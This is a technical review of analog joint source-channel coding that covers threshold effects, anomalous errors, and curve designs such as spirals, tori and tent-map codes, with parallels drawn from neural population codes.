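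A sharp break appears only when the bandwidth can grow without limit. Merhav increases the signal's duration T at fixed power and makes the bandwidth grow as exp(RT), where R is a rate the designer chooses. The chance of mistaking the signal for any one distant alternative shrinks exponentially with T, but the number of alternatives grows exponentially. If R is above the channel's capacity, the number of alternatives grows faster than the chance of confusing the signal with each one shrinks, so the chance of an anomalous error approaches 1. If R is below capacity, the chance of an anomalous error approaches 0 for suitable signals. Merhav compares the break to a phase transition in a disordered magnetic material, where a small change in temperature changes the behaviour of the whole system.

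Floor and Ramstad describe a related effect, in which the length of a noise vector, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, varies less as dimensions are added and in the limit equals σ with certainty. With many dimensions, a tube slightly wider than the typical noise therefore contains almost all of it, while a slightly narrower one contains almost none. In four dimensions the length still varies a good deal from one transmission to the next, so the decoder starts choosing wrong folds well before typical noise reaches halfway to the next fold. At the threshold of the a = 8 curve, the halfway point is still 3.6 standard deviations away.

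### Why Fisher information misses the threshold

Because Fisher information depends only on the speed at the point sent, it is 1,283/σ² for a = 8 at every noise level. The Cramér–Rao bound is still a valid lower limit for unbiased estimators past the threshold, but the nearest-point decoder no longer comes close to it. The decoder's estimated error is 15 times the bound at σ = 0.1 and 88 times at σ = 0.2.

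In the extreme case, the curve puts all its power in the fast hand, and eight source values share every point. Its Fisher information is nearly twice as high, but even without noise the decoder can only guess among the eight values. The mean squared error is about 0.086, no better than ignoring the signal and guessing at random.

Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, give a similar example using single neurons. One neuron's average response rises steadily as a stimulus x increases. A second neuron's response rises at the same rate up to x = 0, then falls at that rate. With equal noise, the two have the same Fisher information everywhere. But the second neuron responds identically to x and −x, so it gives no information about which side of zero the stimulus is on.

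Their remedy is to measure sensitivity at every scale. They blur the stimulus by adding random noise to it, compute the Fisher information of the blurred stimulus, and repeat with more blur. The Fisher information summed over all levels of blur is larger for the first neuron. Averaged over the stimuli, this sum equals twice the mutual information, the total amount the responses reveal about the stimulus.

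Engineers usually turn to the Ziv–Zakai bound instead. It treats estimation as a set of choices between two source values a distance δ apart. For a curve in Gaussian noise, even the best decoder gets such a choice wrong with probability Q(d(δ)/2σ) when the two values are equally likely. If the source is uniform on an interval of length 1 and the self-distance depends only on δ, the bound is

D ≥ ∫₀¹ δ(1 − δ) Q(d(δ)/2σ) dδ.

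The steep rise of d(δ) from zero contributes almost exactly σ²/‖S′‖², the Cramér–Rao value. Each later dip adds to the integral, so the bound includes the error from confusing distant values. *Ziv-Zakai Bound for Near-Field Localization and Sensing* (2026) applies the bound to large antenna arrays that locate a nearby transmitter. Positions far from the true one can fit the received signal almost as well, and the Cramér–Rao bound does not include the resulting large errors.

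The Ziv–Zakai bound can fall below the real error because it compares candidate values only in pairs. *Quantum amplitude estimation beyond power-of-two schedules* (2026) applies it to a quantum-computing task that combines coarse and fine measurements of one number. In three test cases, the achieved errors were 4%, 6% and 35% above the bound. In one of these cases, the error was 22% above the Cramér–Rao bound, and most of that excess turned out to be unavoidable because of ambiguity. The paper describes a bound that compares many candidates at once as an open problem.

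### The same trade-off in populations of neurons

The split between small and anomalous errors also occurs without radio signals or Gaussian noise. Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, found it in a model of how neurons represent an angle. Each of N neurons has a preferred angle and fires most often when the stimulus is close to it. The N spike counts are the coordinates of a point. As the angle changes, the average counts trace a closed curve, which they call the coding line.

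The designer chooses the tuning width w, the range of angles to which each neuron responds. Narrower tuning makes the coding line longer, which reduces small errors, called local errors in the paper. But fewer neurons then respond to any given angle, so the line passes closer to the origin, where no neuron fires. Because spikes occur at random, sometimes none of the neurons fire and the decoder has to guess. The paper calls the resulting error a threshold error.

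Kim and colleagues add the two contributions:

D ≈ (w/αN)(1 − p₀) + (π²/3)p₀, with p₀ ≈ exp(−cNw).

Here p₀ is the chance of silence, π²/3 is the mean squared error of a random guess, in radians squared, and α and c depend on the firing rates and the observation time. As with the folded curve, one term changes gradually while the other changes exponentially.

The width w that minimises the sum is proportional to (ln N)/N, and the resulting error is proportional to (ln N)/N². Using Fisher information alone would give a width proportional to 1/N and a predicted error proportional to 1/N². The tuning would then be too narrow, by a factor that grows with the number of neurons. The paper's simulations, with 64 to 2,048 neurons and a maximum-likelihood decoder, matched the logarithmic corrections.

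Large errors in this model come mainly from silence, whereas on the a = 8 curve they come mainly from noise carrying the signal to a neighbouring fold. Another version of the model added a low background firing rate, so neurons sometimes fired without a stimulus near their preferred angle. Large errors then came mainly from chance activity in neurons far from the true angle, which is closer to picking a wrong fold. The best width and the error scaled with N as before.

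A similar pattern appears in a model of short-term memory, where a bump of activity on a ring of neurons stores an angle. The bump drifted slowly when the connections between neurons were broad. Narrow connections reduced the drift, but the bump occasionally collapsed and formed again elsewhere on the ring. *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli* reports a similar mix of errors for neurons with randomly placed receptive fields, the ranges of stimuli to which they respond. Most errors were local and a few were very large, but the large ones dominated when the fields were small.

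In *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?*, Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues (2023) studied a system more like the two rotating hands. Its neurons respond at several evenly spaced stimulus values, as grid cells respond at several places. One group of neurons gives a coarse reading, and another gives a finer one that repeats. The decoder makes a catastrophic error, their term for an anomalous one, when the two readings disagree by more than a certain amount.

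The threshold can also be calculated from the two hands. The fast hand narrows x down to eight candidates 1/8 apart, and the slow hand determines which one to use. This choice is wrong when the two readings disagree by more than 1/16. Under weak noise their disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.227σ, so an error requires a deviation of 0.276/σ standard deviations. The self-distance gave a slightly smaller value, 0.269/σ, because it measures the gap straight across rather than along the torus.

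For neurons, waiting longer has the same effect as reducing the noise, because more spikes arrive. Lenninger and colleagues therefore express the threshold as the minimum decoding time needed for the mean squared error to fall to twice the Cramér–Rao bound. On the a = 8 curve, this criterion is met where anomalous and weak-noise errors are equal. In simulations of 600 neurons, a formula based on the disagreement between two groups accounted for at least 92% of the variation in this time. Codes with higher Fisher information generally needed longer.

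They also found that a code with the lower mean squared error can still make occasional large errors. In one comparison, neurons with a single preferred value had the lower mean squared error for about the first 30 milliseconds, and the repeating code had the lower one after that. Just after this switch, the repeating code still made occasional errors that spanned much of the stimulus range. An engineer for whom one such error would be a disaster should therefore limit the chance of a wrong fold as well as the mean squared error.

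## Choosing the shape of the curve

Curves of the same length but different shapes can have very different thresholds. Vaishampayan and Costa (2003), in *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control*, judged a curve by its total length and the smallest distance between its folds. The noise level determines how large that distance must be. The designer then looks for the longest curve that maintains this distance without exceeding the power limit.

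### What makes a shape good

Four properties help:

- The folds are evenly spaced. The closest pair sets the threshold, so a wider gap anywhere else is room that more curve could have used.
- The bends are gentle. By the tube condition, the radius of curvature should exceed half the fold spacing.
- The curve fills the region that the power limit allows, including the interior.
- Common source values lie near the origin, where they cost little power.

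The last two are connected. On a Gaussian channel with limited average power, the ideal distribution of transmitted numbers is Gaussian, with most values near zero and fewer further out. The doctoral thesis *On the Design and Analysis of Shannon-Kotel’nikov Mappings for Joint-Source-Channel Coding* (2007) shows that the loss from any other distribution equals its relative entropy to that Gaussian, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. Spreading the numbers evenly over an interval loses 0.25 bits per channel use, equivalent to about 1.5 dB of SNR.

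Buvarp and colleagues combine several of these properties in one score, the tube density. They take the thickest tube that fits around the curve without overlapping itself, and divide its volume by that of the ball enclosing it:

density = L · V_{N−1}(ρ) / V_N(1 + ρ).

Here L is the curve's length, ρ is the tube's radius, V_k(r) is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r, and the curve lies on a sphere of radius 1.

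A high density doesn't guarantee a good code. A four-dimensional curve whose hands turn once and twice has a density of 0.38 with the best power split between them, while the a = 8 curve has a density of only 0.23. But the denser curve has a length of 8.9, compared with 35.8 for the a = 8 curve, so its SDR at σ = 0.05 is 12 dB lower. Its tube is far thicker than that noise requires. Density is useful for comparing curves with similar tube radii.

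### The double spiral

With two channel uses, the usual choice is a pair of interleaved Archimedean spirals, one for positive source values and one for negative. For positive x,

S(x) = (Δ/π) φ (cos φ, sin φ),

where the angle φ increases with x. For negative x, the transmitter sends −S(−x). A straight line outward from the centre crosses the two arms alternately, and the crossings are Δ apart.

The length of the spiral from the centre to angle φ is about Δφ²/2π, so φ must grow as the square root of |x| for constant speed. Khina and colleagues adjust the speed by replacing x with sign(x)|x|^λ before placing it on the spiral. If the angle is proportional to this value, λ = ½ gives nearly constant speed.

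At constant speed the transmitted power is proportional to |x|, so a Gaussian source, whose values cluster near zero, suits the spiral well. The power limit also changes the best choice of stretch. Extra length near the centre pushes every larger value outward and raises its power, whereas extra length near the rim affects only rare values. Minimising the weak-noise error at fixed average power gives

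v(x) ∝ [p(x) / P(|X| > x)]^(1/3) for x > 0,

where P(|X| > x) is the chance of a value further from zero than x. For a Gaussian source, this speed at three standard deviations is 1.6 times the speed at the centre. When the length was fixed instead of the power, the best speed there was only 22% of the central one. The refinement is hardly worth making, since it lowers the error by just 3% compared with constant speed.

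At an SNR of 20 dB, a constant-speed spiral with Δ = 9σ has an estimated SDR of about 33 dB for a Gaussian source. Repetition over two channel uses gives 23 dB, and OPTA is 40 dB.

The spiral has two weaknesses. Neighbouring arms carry values of opposite sign, so a jump between them turns x into a value close to −x. The spiral also bends most sharply at the centre, where the most probable values lie. The radius of curvature there is Δ/(2π), well below the Δ/2 that the tube condition requires. In the example, about 11% of transmissions fall on the part that bends too sharply.

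A flat spiral also has no obvious extension to more channel uses. Buvarp and colleagues report that an earlier design for three uses, which combined a spiral with a quantiser, remained far from OPTA.

### Parallel line segments

Straight segments avoid curvature. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1. The transmitter divides this range into five equal pieces, sends the number of the piece on the first channel use, and sends the position within the piece on the second. In the plane, the signal points form five parallel segments. Floor and Ramstad's definition of Shannon–Kotelnikov mappings allows a curve in several pieces, so it includes such hybrids of digital and analog transmission.

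At 20 dB, with equal power on the two channel uses, the lines are 7.1σ apart and each is 34.6σ long. The weak-noise error is 3.3×10⁻⁵, decoding to the wrong line adds 1.3×10⁻⁵, and the SDR is 32.5 dB.

Breaking the source into pieces does no damage by itself. The values 0.199 and 0.201 now lie at opposite ends of different lines, so the receiver can easily tell them apart. A continuous zigzag would do slightly worse. If all the lines run in the same direction, a jump to the next line always causes an error of 0.2. On a zigzag, the error varies between 0 and 0.4, and its mean square is a third larger.

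The main loss comes from the square outline. Points in the corners use a lot of power, and both coordinates are uniformly distributed, which loses 0.25 bits on each channel use. A Gaussian source increases the loss, because equal pieces give rare values as much room as common ones.

### Pulse position and frequency modulation

Pulse-position modulation sends a single pulse of fixed energy E at a time determined by x. If the coordinates are successive time slots, sliding the pulse from one slot to the next moves the signal from one axis towards another. Shannon's chain of quarter circles is an idealised version of this path.

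Two pulses that don't overlap are at right angles in signal space, so they are √(2E) apart however far they are separated in time. The self-distance therefore rises to √(2E) and stays there. This spacing is even, but it makes poor use of the space, because each extra slot adds only one quarter circle and the length grows only in proportion to N. With E = 1 and four slots, the curve is 4.7 long, shorter than the plain circle. Because the self-distance is flat, noise is also equally likely to produce a false pulse in any slot. The risk therefore grows with the number of slots, and the errors range over the whole source interval.

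Frequency modulation can send a single number as a tone lasting T seconds, with frequency f₀ + Bx. Measuring time from the middle of the tone, and assuming that f₀ is high, the self-distance is

d(δ)² = 2E [1 − sin(πBTδ)/(πBTδ)].

The stretch is πBT√(E/3), so doubling the frequency range B doubles it. The nearest fold stays at a distance of 1.32√E, slightly closer than for separate pulses. As with pulses, a wider range uses more bandwidth and increases the number of wrong frequencies that the receiver could pick because of noise.

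The threshold effect is audible in FM radio. The receiver follows the phase of the carrier wave, and the sound is proportional to how fast the phase changes. When the carrier is strong, noise shifts the phase slightly and produces a faint hiss. When the carrier is weak, the noise occasionally exceeds it for a moment and swings the combined signal once around the origin, so the measured phase slips by a whole turn. This produces a short spike in the sound, heard as a click.

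Two phases a full turn apart correspond to the same point on a circle, so the receiver can't distinguish them if it fails to track the number of turns. A conventional FM receiver typically reaches this threshold at a carrier-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB. Below that ratio, clicks in the output soon merge into a crackle.

### Curves on spheres and flat tori

The curve with two rotating hands is one of a family that Vaishampayan and Costa generated from a linear equation,

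S′(x) = A S(x),

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Such a matrix makes S′ perpendicular to S, so the point never leaves its sphere. It also keeps the speed constant. In suitable coordinates the solutions are sets of rotating hands. The original design gave the hands equal lengths and made each one turn a times as fast as the one before.

For two hands of lengths c₁ and c₂ that make u₁ and u₂ turns, with no common factor, the length and the gap between folds are

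L = 2π√(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂²) and gap = 4π²c₁c₂/L.

The gap is measured along the torus. Every point on the curve has the same stretch, power and distance to its neighbours, which suits a uniform source. However, the curve leaves the interior of the sphere unused, and a single torus covers little of the sphere's surface. If the source is not uniform, common values also use as much power as rare ones.

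In *Curves on torus layers and coding for continuous alphabet sources* (2012), Campello, Torezzan and Costa fill more of the sphere by using several tori at once. Changing the lengths of the hands, while keeping the sum of their squares at 1, gives a different torus on the same sphere. The smallest distance between two tori is the Euclidean distance between their vectors of hand lengths. The designer picks tori at least one fold spacing apart, winds a curve round each, and divides the source range among the curves.

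Even two tori improve the worked example. On the first, a slow hand of length 0.874 turns once while a fast hand of length 0.485 turns ten times. The second swaps the roles of the two pairs of coordinates. The tori are 0.55 apart and the folds on each are 0.53 apart, almost the same as for a = 8. The total length rises from 35.8 to 61.9, which would raise the SDR by 4.8 dB.

Each curve now carries only half of the source range, so the closed curves must be opened, which reduces this gain. Leaving out one turn of the fast hand, a tenth of each curve, puts the ends one fold apart and leaves a gain of 3.8 dB.

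Three hands leave room for more layers. Campello and colleagues simulated six tori in six dimensions with a uniform source and compared them with Vaishampayan and Costa's single curve for a = 18. When both designs had the same threshold, the layered one had an SDR about 13 dB higher. When both had the same weak-noise error, the layered one had a threshold SNR about 5 dB lower. Six layers that each matched the single curve would have gained 15.6 dB, so sharing the sphere reduced the gain by only about 2.6 dB.

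To improve the family, Buvarp and colleagues instead gave the hands low whole-number speeds (1, 2, 3 and so on) and searched for the hand lengths with the highest tube density. For three hands, the speeds 1, 3 and 5 gave a density of 0.122, slightly higher than the 0.112 for 1, 2 and 3. The speeds 1, 4 and 5 reached only 0.063.

Tests of these curves on very poor channels used a neural network as the decoder. Below −5 dB, the curves with up to ten channel uses came within 5 dB of OPTA. Repetition comes almost as close, at 5.7 dB below OPTA with ten uses at −5 dB. With 100 uses at −5 dB, the best network tested reached an SDR of 13 dB. Repetition with the best linear estimator does better, with an SDR of 1 + 100 × 0.316 = 32.6, or 15.1 dB.

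### Codes from chaotic maps

Chen and Wornell (1998), in *Analog Error-Correcting Codes Based on Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, generate the coordinates by applying one simple function repeatedly. Let x lie between −1 and 1. The transmitter sends x₀ = x, then

x₁ = 1 − 2|x₀|, x₂ = 1 − 2|x₁|,

and so on. This function is the tent map, named after the shape of its graph. Each application doubles the difference between two nearby values, as long as they have the same sign. This exponential separation is a mark of chaos, and here it provides the stretch. After N transmissions the squared stretch is 1 + 4 + … + 4^(N−1) = (4^N − 1)/3. The resulting curve consists of straight pieces joined at sharp corners.

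The decoder needs the sign of the previous value to work back to it, but the absolute value removed that sign. If the decoder knew every sign, it could recover x from the last reading alone with a mean squared error of σ²/4^(N−1). *Analog Turbo Codes* (2013) gives σ²/2^(N−1), but the base should be 4 because each backward step halves the error and so quarters its square.

Sign errors are the main weakness. The values x and −x differ only in their first reading, so their signal points are only 2|x| apart. *Analog Turbo Codes* points out that the first sign has the least protection and causes the largest errors. The decoder gets this sign wrong with probability Q(|x|/σ), which produces an error of 2|x|. Averaged over a uniform source, this adds about 1.06σ³ to the mean squared error, and mistakes in later signs raise the total to roughly 1.3σ³.

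That figure doesn't depend on N, so more channel uses cannot lower it. In Chen and Wornell's simulations, the error likewise falls exponentially as N grows until it reaches a floor set by the SNR. At an SNR of 20 dB, the floor corresponds to an SDR of about 31 dB. Repetition reaches that level with 13 channel uses and does better with more.

The tent map does have a fast decoder, and its floor drops as the channel improves. Chen and Wornell conclude that it eventually overtakes any digital code with a fixed number of levels, because such codes stop improving. *Analysis of Performance of Linear Analog Codes* (2015) rates the tent map's general performance far below that of digital codes, but reports that a later chaotic code, designed to protect the signs more equally, came close to digital codes.

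A related construction by Vaishampayan and Costa computes each transmitted number by multiplying the previous one by a whole number and keeping only the fractional part. Each transmission therefore reveals later digits of x. The fractional part jumps from almost 1 to 0, so a little noise near the jump can change a digit. *Few-Shot Channel-Agnostic Analog Coding* assigns the digits of x to the channel uses in turn, and leaves gaps to guard against such errors by never using the first or last symbol available for each digit. More symbols are available for later digits, so the gaps waste a smaller share of them.

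The table compares the families at an SNR of 20 dB. The SDRs are estimates from the formulas for small errors and wrong folds.

| Shape | Channel uses | Estimated SDR | Repetition | OPTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double spiral | 2 | 33 dB | 23.0 dB | 40.1 dB |
| Five line segments | 2 | 32.5 dB | 23.0 dB | 40.1 dB |
| Quarter circles (pulse position) | 4 | 28.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 80.2 dB |
| Tent map | 4 | 31 dB | 26.0 dB | 80.2 dB |
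| Two hands, a = 8 | 4 | 46.3 dB | 26.0 dB | 80.2 dB |
| Two tori | 4 | 50.1 dB | 26.0 dB | 80.2 dB |

The spiral's figure is for a Gaussian source and the others are for a uniform source, whose theoretical limit can be up to 1.5 dB higher than the OPTA shown. The two torus designs could also fit some more turns at this noise level.

### Searching for the best shape

Instead of starting from a formula, a designer can let a computer move the signal points. Akyol, Rose and Ramstad (2010), in *Optimal Mappings for Joint Source Channel Coding*, alternate between the two ends of the link:

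1. Hold the encoder fixed and compute the best decoder, which returns the average source value given the received point.
2. Hold the decoder fixed and move every signal point a small step. One part of the step pulls the point towards the origin to save power. The other pushes it to where the decoder's output is closer to the true value.
3. Repeat until the combined cost of error and power stops falling.

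Each step improves the mapping, but the search can stop at a shape that is better only than similar shapes. Akyol and colleagues therefore started from a spiral. For a Gaussian source and two channel uses, the optimised mapping had a higher SDR than the spiral at every SNR they tested, from about 5 to 25 dB, but it still fell well short of OPTA. They suggest that either no code that sends one number at a time can come much closer, or the search stopped at a poor shape.

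The method came much closer to the limit on the reverse problem, sending two source numbers in one channel use. At an SNR of 40 dB it reached an SDR of 19.4 dB, compared with an OPTA of 20.0 dB. The optimised mapping still looked like a spiral, with visible differences between the arms. In another test, which used a source whose distribution had two separate peaks and a single channel use, the best mapping was nearly straight across each peak but far from a straight line overall.

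In a doctoral thesis, Floor (2008) replaced the continuous source with a finite list of values and used an algorithm to place the corresponding channel points under a power limit. The layouts it found for two channel uses inspired the spiral design. Hekland, Floor and Ramstad (2009), in *Shannon-kotel-nikov mappings in joint source-channel coding*, then optimised a mapping of this kind for a Gaussian source. Its quality changed gradually when the transmitter misestimated the channel.

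Later searches found less regular shapes. *Deterministic Annealing Based Optimization for Zero-Delay Source-Channel Coding in Networks* (2015) applies one such search to two correlated sources with separate transmitters. The method starts with a random assignment and slowly reduces the randomness, which makes it less likely to settle early on a poor shape. Like a spiral, the resulting mappings put likely values near the origin and move outwards in a roughly circular way. They otherwise look very different from a spiral, and the paper concludes that filling the channel space with a spiral is sometimes suboptimal.

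Engineers can also train two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, together to reduce the squared error. The encoder turns x into N numbers, a scaling step enforces the power limit, simulated noise corrupts the numbers, and the decoder estimates x. Buvarp and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind performed well for Gaussian sources at low SNR, but they train only the decoder in their own system. Training both networks, like the alternating search, can stop at a poor shape. If the curve becomes nearly straight, further training may never produce a useful fold.

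### Whether optimised curves straighten as noise rises

Floor and Ramstad note that numerically optimised mappings bend less at lower SNR. This is because the folds have to move apart as the noise grows, so the same region holds fewer of them. On a very poor channel, repetition is already close to OPTA, so folding the curve can improve on it only slightly.

Evidence from trained neural networks is less direct. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks to report whether exactly one of two angles lay in a chosen half of the circle. Adding more random noise to the angles during training lowered the curvature of the internal representation near the centres of the classes.

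This resembles the straightening of optimised curves, but Brandon and colleagues measured Gaussian curvature, a property of surfaces that a single curve doesn't have. Past a certain noise level it became negative, and it grew more negative as the noise increased, so the surface did not simply flatten. The noise also entered through the input, whereas channel noise is added after encoding. A closer parallel is their finding that networks trained without noise stretched the representation strongly near the boundaries between classes, where a small change in angle alters the answer, while networks trained with more noise stretched it less.

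## Choosing the noise level to design for, and the limits on any choice

After choosing a shape, the designer decides how tightly to fold it. The best compromise between small errors and wrong folds depends on σ, so each design suits one noise level best.

### Balancing the two errors

On the curve with two rotating hands, the whole number a controls the folding. For each a, the designer computes the speed and the first dip of the self-distance, adds the weak-noise and anomalous errors, and keeps the a with the lowest sum. The errors below are in millionths.

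| σ | a | Gap between folds | Weak-noise error | Anomalous error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.984 | 29.80 | 0.05 | 29.85 |
| 0.1 | **5** | 0.820 | 19.48 | 1.54 | **21.03** |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.700 | 13.69 | 12.39 | 26.08 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.609 | 10.13 | 46.17 | 56.30 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 0.481 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 1.56 |
| 0.05 | **10** | 0.435 | 1.25 | 0.13 | **1.39** |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.397 | 1.04 | 0.59 | 1.62 |

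The best a is 5 at σ = 0.1 and 10 at σ = 0.05. Halving the noise and raising a from 5 to 10 cuts the error about 15-fold, from 2.1×10⁻⁵ to 1.4×10⁻⁶. If a stayed at 5, the weak-noise part of the error would fall only fourfold, and the total error would be 4.9×10⁻⁶, 3.5 times as large as with the redesigned curve.

Near a = 10, lengthening the curve by 1% lowers the weak-noise error by 2% but raises the anomalous error by about 17%. The total error is lowest where these two changes cancel, with the anomalous error about an eighth of the weak-noise error. The folds are then 8 to 9 standard deviations apart, which is a reasonable starting point for other curves too.

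Underestimating the noise increases the error more than overestimating it. If a designer picks a = 10 and σ turns out to be 0.1, the error is 3.0×10⁻⁴, which is 14 times the best achievable with this family and worse than the plain circle. When the noise varies, the designer can minimise the total error averaged over the noise levels. If σ is 0.05 for 99% of transmissions and 0.1 for the rest, the best a is 7 rather than 10, because even rare strong noise would add a lot to the error of a tightly folded curve.

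### How much curve fits in the available space

A packing argument limits what any redesign can achieve. Suppose the power limit keeps every signal point within a distance R of the origin, and the curve needs a clear tube of radius kσ around it. The tube's volume is about the curve's length L times the volume of an (N−1)-dimensional ball of radius kσ. The whole tube must fit in an N-dimensional ball of radius R + kσ, so

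L ≤ V_N(R + kσ) / V_{N−1}(kσ),

where V_m(r) is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius r. For small σ the right-hand side is of order R^N/σ^(N−1). Putting this length into the weak-noise formula D ≈ σ²/L² gives an error of order σ^(2N) at best. OPTA has the same growth rate, since (1 + P/σ²)^N is close to P^N/σ^(2N) when the noise is weak.

The weak-noise formula assumes a nearest-point decoder and constant speed. Merhav (2018), in *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Estimation Performance and Outage Exponents in Nonlinear Modulation*, removes both assumptions:

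1. Mark M + 1 equally spaced source values. Their signal points are on average at most L/M from their neighbours, because a straight line is never longer than the curve between the same two points.
2. Choose M so that this average is about 2σ. Even the best decoder then confuses neighbouring values with a probability of at least about Q(1), or 16%.
3. Confusing values 1/M apart produces a squared error of order 1/M², which is of order σ²/L².

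A better decoder or a well-chosen variation in speed can therefore reduce the constant in front of σ²/L², but it cannot change how the error depends on the length L.

### Why two rotating hands fall short

In four dimensions, the packing limit allows an error proportional to σ⁸, so halving the noise could reduce the error 256-fold. For the two-handed curve, the reduction was only 15-fold because the curve stays on a torus of fixed area. Halving the gap between folds there only doubles the curve's length, whereas the packing limit would allow eight times the length.

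| Region the curve fills | Length grows as | Error falls as | Gain from halving σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redesign | constant | σ² | 4 |
| One torus | 1/σ | σ⁴ | 16 |
| Layers of tori on one sphere | 1/σ² | σ⁶ | 64 |
| The whole ball | 1/σ³ | σ⁸ | 256 |

The actual gain on one torus was 15 rather than 16 because rare strong noise requires extra spacing, which the table does not include. Adding tori on the same sphere recovers one of the two missing factors of length, and nesting spheres of different radii inside the ball recovers the other.

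*Robust Joint Source-Channel Coding for Delay-Limited Applications* (Taherzadeh and Khandani, 2008) describes the same shortfall for any number of hands. Each hand needs two coordinates, so a code with N hands uses 2N channel dimensions, but its SDR grows only at the rate of a code with N dimensions. In the worked example, raising the SNR from 14 to 20 dB raises the best SDR from 36.0 to 47.8 dB and OPTA from 56.6 to 80.2 dB, so the gap between them widens by about 12 dB.

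### The cost of Gaussian tails

Even if a curve with evenly spaced folds fills the whole ball, its mean squared error doesn't fall quite as fast as σ^(2N). Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so if the tube's radius is a fixed multiple of σ, the chance of decoding to the wrong fold doesn't shrink with σ, while the mean squared error from small errors falls as σ^(2N). To make the contribution from anomalous errors fall as fast, the designer has to increase that multiple as σ shrinks.

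Kleiner and Rimoldi give an explicit rule for how much. Their code rounds the source to a multiple of 1/β, magnifies the rounding error by β, and repeats. It sends the rounded values on the first N−1 channel uses and the last rounding error, unrounded, on the final use. They set

β² = k · SNR / (N ln SNR),

where the constant k comes from their bound on the rounding mistakes. With the value of k in their proof, neighbouring levels are σ√(8N ln SNR) apart. For N = 2 that is 8.6σ at an SNR of 20 dB and 12.1σ at 40 dB.

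This wider spacing produces the logarithmic divisor in their SDR, which is equivalent to an error proportional to σ^(2N) (ln 1/σ)^(N−1). Taherzadeh and Khandani prove matching upper and lower bounds of this form for evenly spaced parallel segments. Doubling the SNR in decibels, say from 20 to 40 dB, widens the gap below OPTA by about 3(N−1) dB.

They also show how uneven spacing can avoid the logarithm. Their code writes x in binary and assigns the digits to the N coordinates in turn. A mistake in an early digit causes a much larger error than one in a late digit, so the code leaves wider gaps between points that differ in an early digit. The gap widens by about one standard deviation with each step towards the earlier digits. The chance of a mistake then falls faster than the resulting error grows, and the total error stays below cσ^(2N), where c depends only on N.

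The printed formula for the digits needs a correction. If each coordinate has k digits, a 1 in position i adds 2^(−i) + 2^(−k)(k − i) to that coordinate. When k is 5 or more, different digit strings can produce the same value under this formula. Changing the amount added to 2^(1−i) − 2^(−k) restores the intended gaps and makes the proof work. The proof still gives little information about practical performance, because its constant contains the factor 2^(8N²), which is 96 dB for N = 2. The real loss is probably far smaller, but the theorem establishes only the growth rate.

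### Ziv's limit on a fixed curve

All these rates are for a curve that the designer changes whenever σ changes. Above its threshold SNR, a fixed curve with finite stretch has an error proportional to σ², so each extra 10 dB of SNR adds only 10 dB to the SDR, whatever N is.

Ziv (1970), in *The behavior of analog communication systems*, proved a broader limit for signals of the form √S · f(t, X), where X is the source, S is the power and f stays the same at every power. For any "practical" f, the mean squared error falls no faster than S⁻² as the power grows. Therefore, no single scheme can match the ideal performance at every power when the channel bandwidth exceeds the number of source values per second, which by the sampling theorem means N is above 2.

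"Practical" refers to a smoothness condition. Taherzadeh and Khandani state it using the average squared distance between the signals for x and x + Δ:

E‖f(x + Δ) − f(x)‖² ≤ AΔ^γ for all Δ up to some Δ₀,

where A, γ and Δ₀ are positive constants. They give the resulting limit as D ≥ cσ^(2/γ), but a straight line contradicts this. A line has γ = 2, which would make its error at least proportional to σ, whereas its actual error is proportional to σ².

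The exponent should be 4/γ. Signals for values of x that differ by Δ are at most about Δ^(γ/2) apart, and the decoder can't reliably distinguish them until this distance is comparable with σ. The error in x is therefore at least about σ^(2/γ), and the squared error at least about σ^(4/γ). This is σ² for γ = 2, as for a smooth curve, and σ⁴ for γ = 1, which matches Ziv's S⁻².

Pulse-position modulation with a perfectly rectangular pulse is an example with γ = 1. Shifting the pulse by Δ changes the signal only in two strips of width Δ, one at each edge, so the squared distance is proportional to Δ. For a fixed pulse width, *Universal Joint Source-Channel Coding Under an Input Energy Constraint* (2021) derives an error bound that falls as the inverse square of the energy-to-noise ratio. The pulse's vertical edges require unlimited bandwidth.

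Taherzadeh and Khandani give a sharper argument for curves of finite length, including curves cut into several pieces. They divide the channel space into cubes of side σ and count the cubes that contain part of the curve. Noise makes points in the same cube hard to tell apart, so if the count is m, the error is at least of order 1/m². A curve of length L passes through about L/σ cubes, which again gives σ²/L². To do better at every noise level, the set of signal points must have detail at ever smaller scales, as a fractal does, and designs for an unknown SNR use this idea.

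Santhi and Vardy, in *Analog Codes on Graphs*, build such a code from infinitely many layers of binary codes and explain that it lies outside the class Ziv considered. They also report a result due to Reznic, Feder and Zamir that if a system is optimal at one sufficiently high SNR, its error can fall no faster than 1/SNR beyond that point, even with unlimited delay. A designer therefore has to choose between optimal performance at one noise level and fast improvement over a range of them.

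### The threshold as a phase transition

Merhav derives the sharp break at capacity from a pulse whose arrival time carries the source value, and he compares the break to a phase transition. The signal lasts T seconds at power P, and the pulse width shrinks as exp(−RT). The receiver compares the received signal with a pulse at every possible time and picks the time that matches best.

For large T, the true time has a score of about PT. There are roughly exp(RT) separate wrong times, each with a random score, and the highest of these scores is about T√(N₀PR), where N₀ is the noise power per unit of bandwidth. The true time scores highest when PT is larger than T√(N₀PR), which means R must be below P/N₀, the capacity C of a channel with unlimited bandwidth.

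In the physical analogy, each possible time corresponds to a state of a disordered magnet, and a high score corresponds to low energy. Below C, one state dominates, and the receiver's probability distribution has a single sharp peak at the true time. Above C, the correct distribution splits into exponentially many spikes scattered over the whole range. A receiver that reports only the highest-scoring time hides this change because it still returns one value. The analogy is close but inexact, because neighbouring scores are correlated, while the energies in the standard model of such magnets are independent.

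Below capacity, Merhav gives the probability of an anomalous error as about exp(−E(R)T), where

E(R) = C/2 − R for R < C/4, and E(R) = (√C − √R)² for C/4 ≤ R < C.

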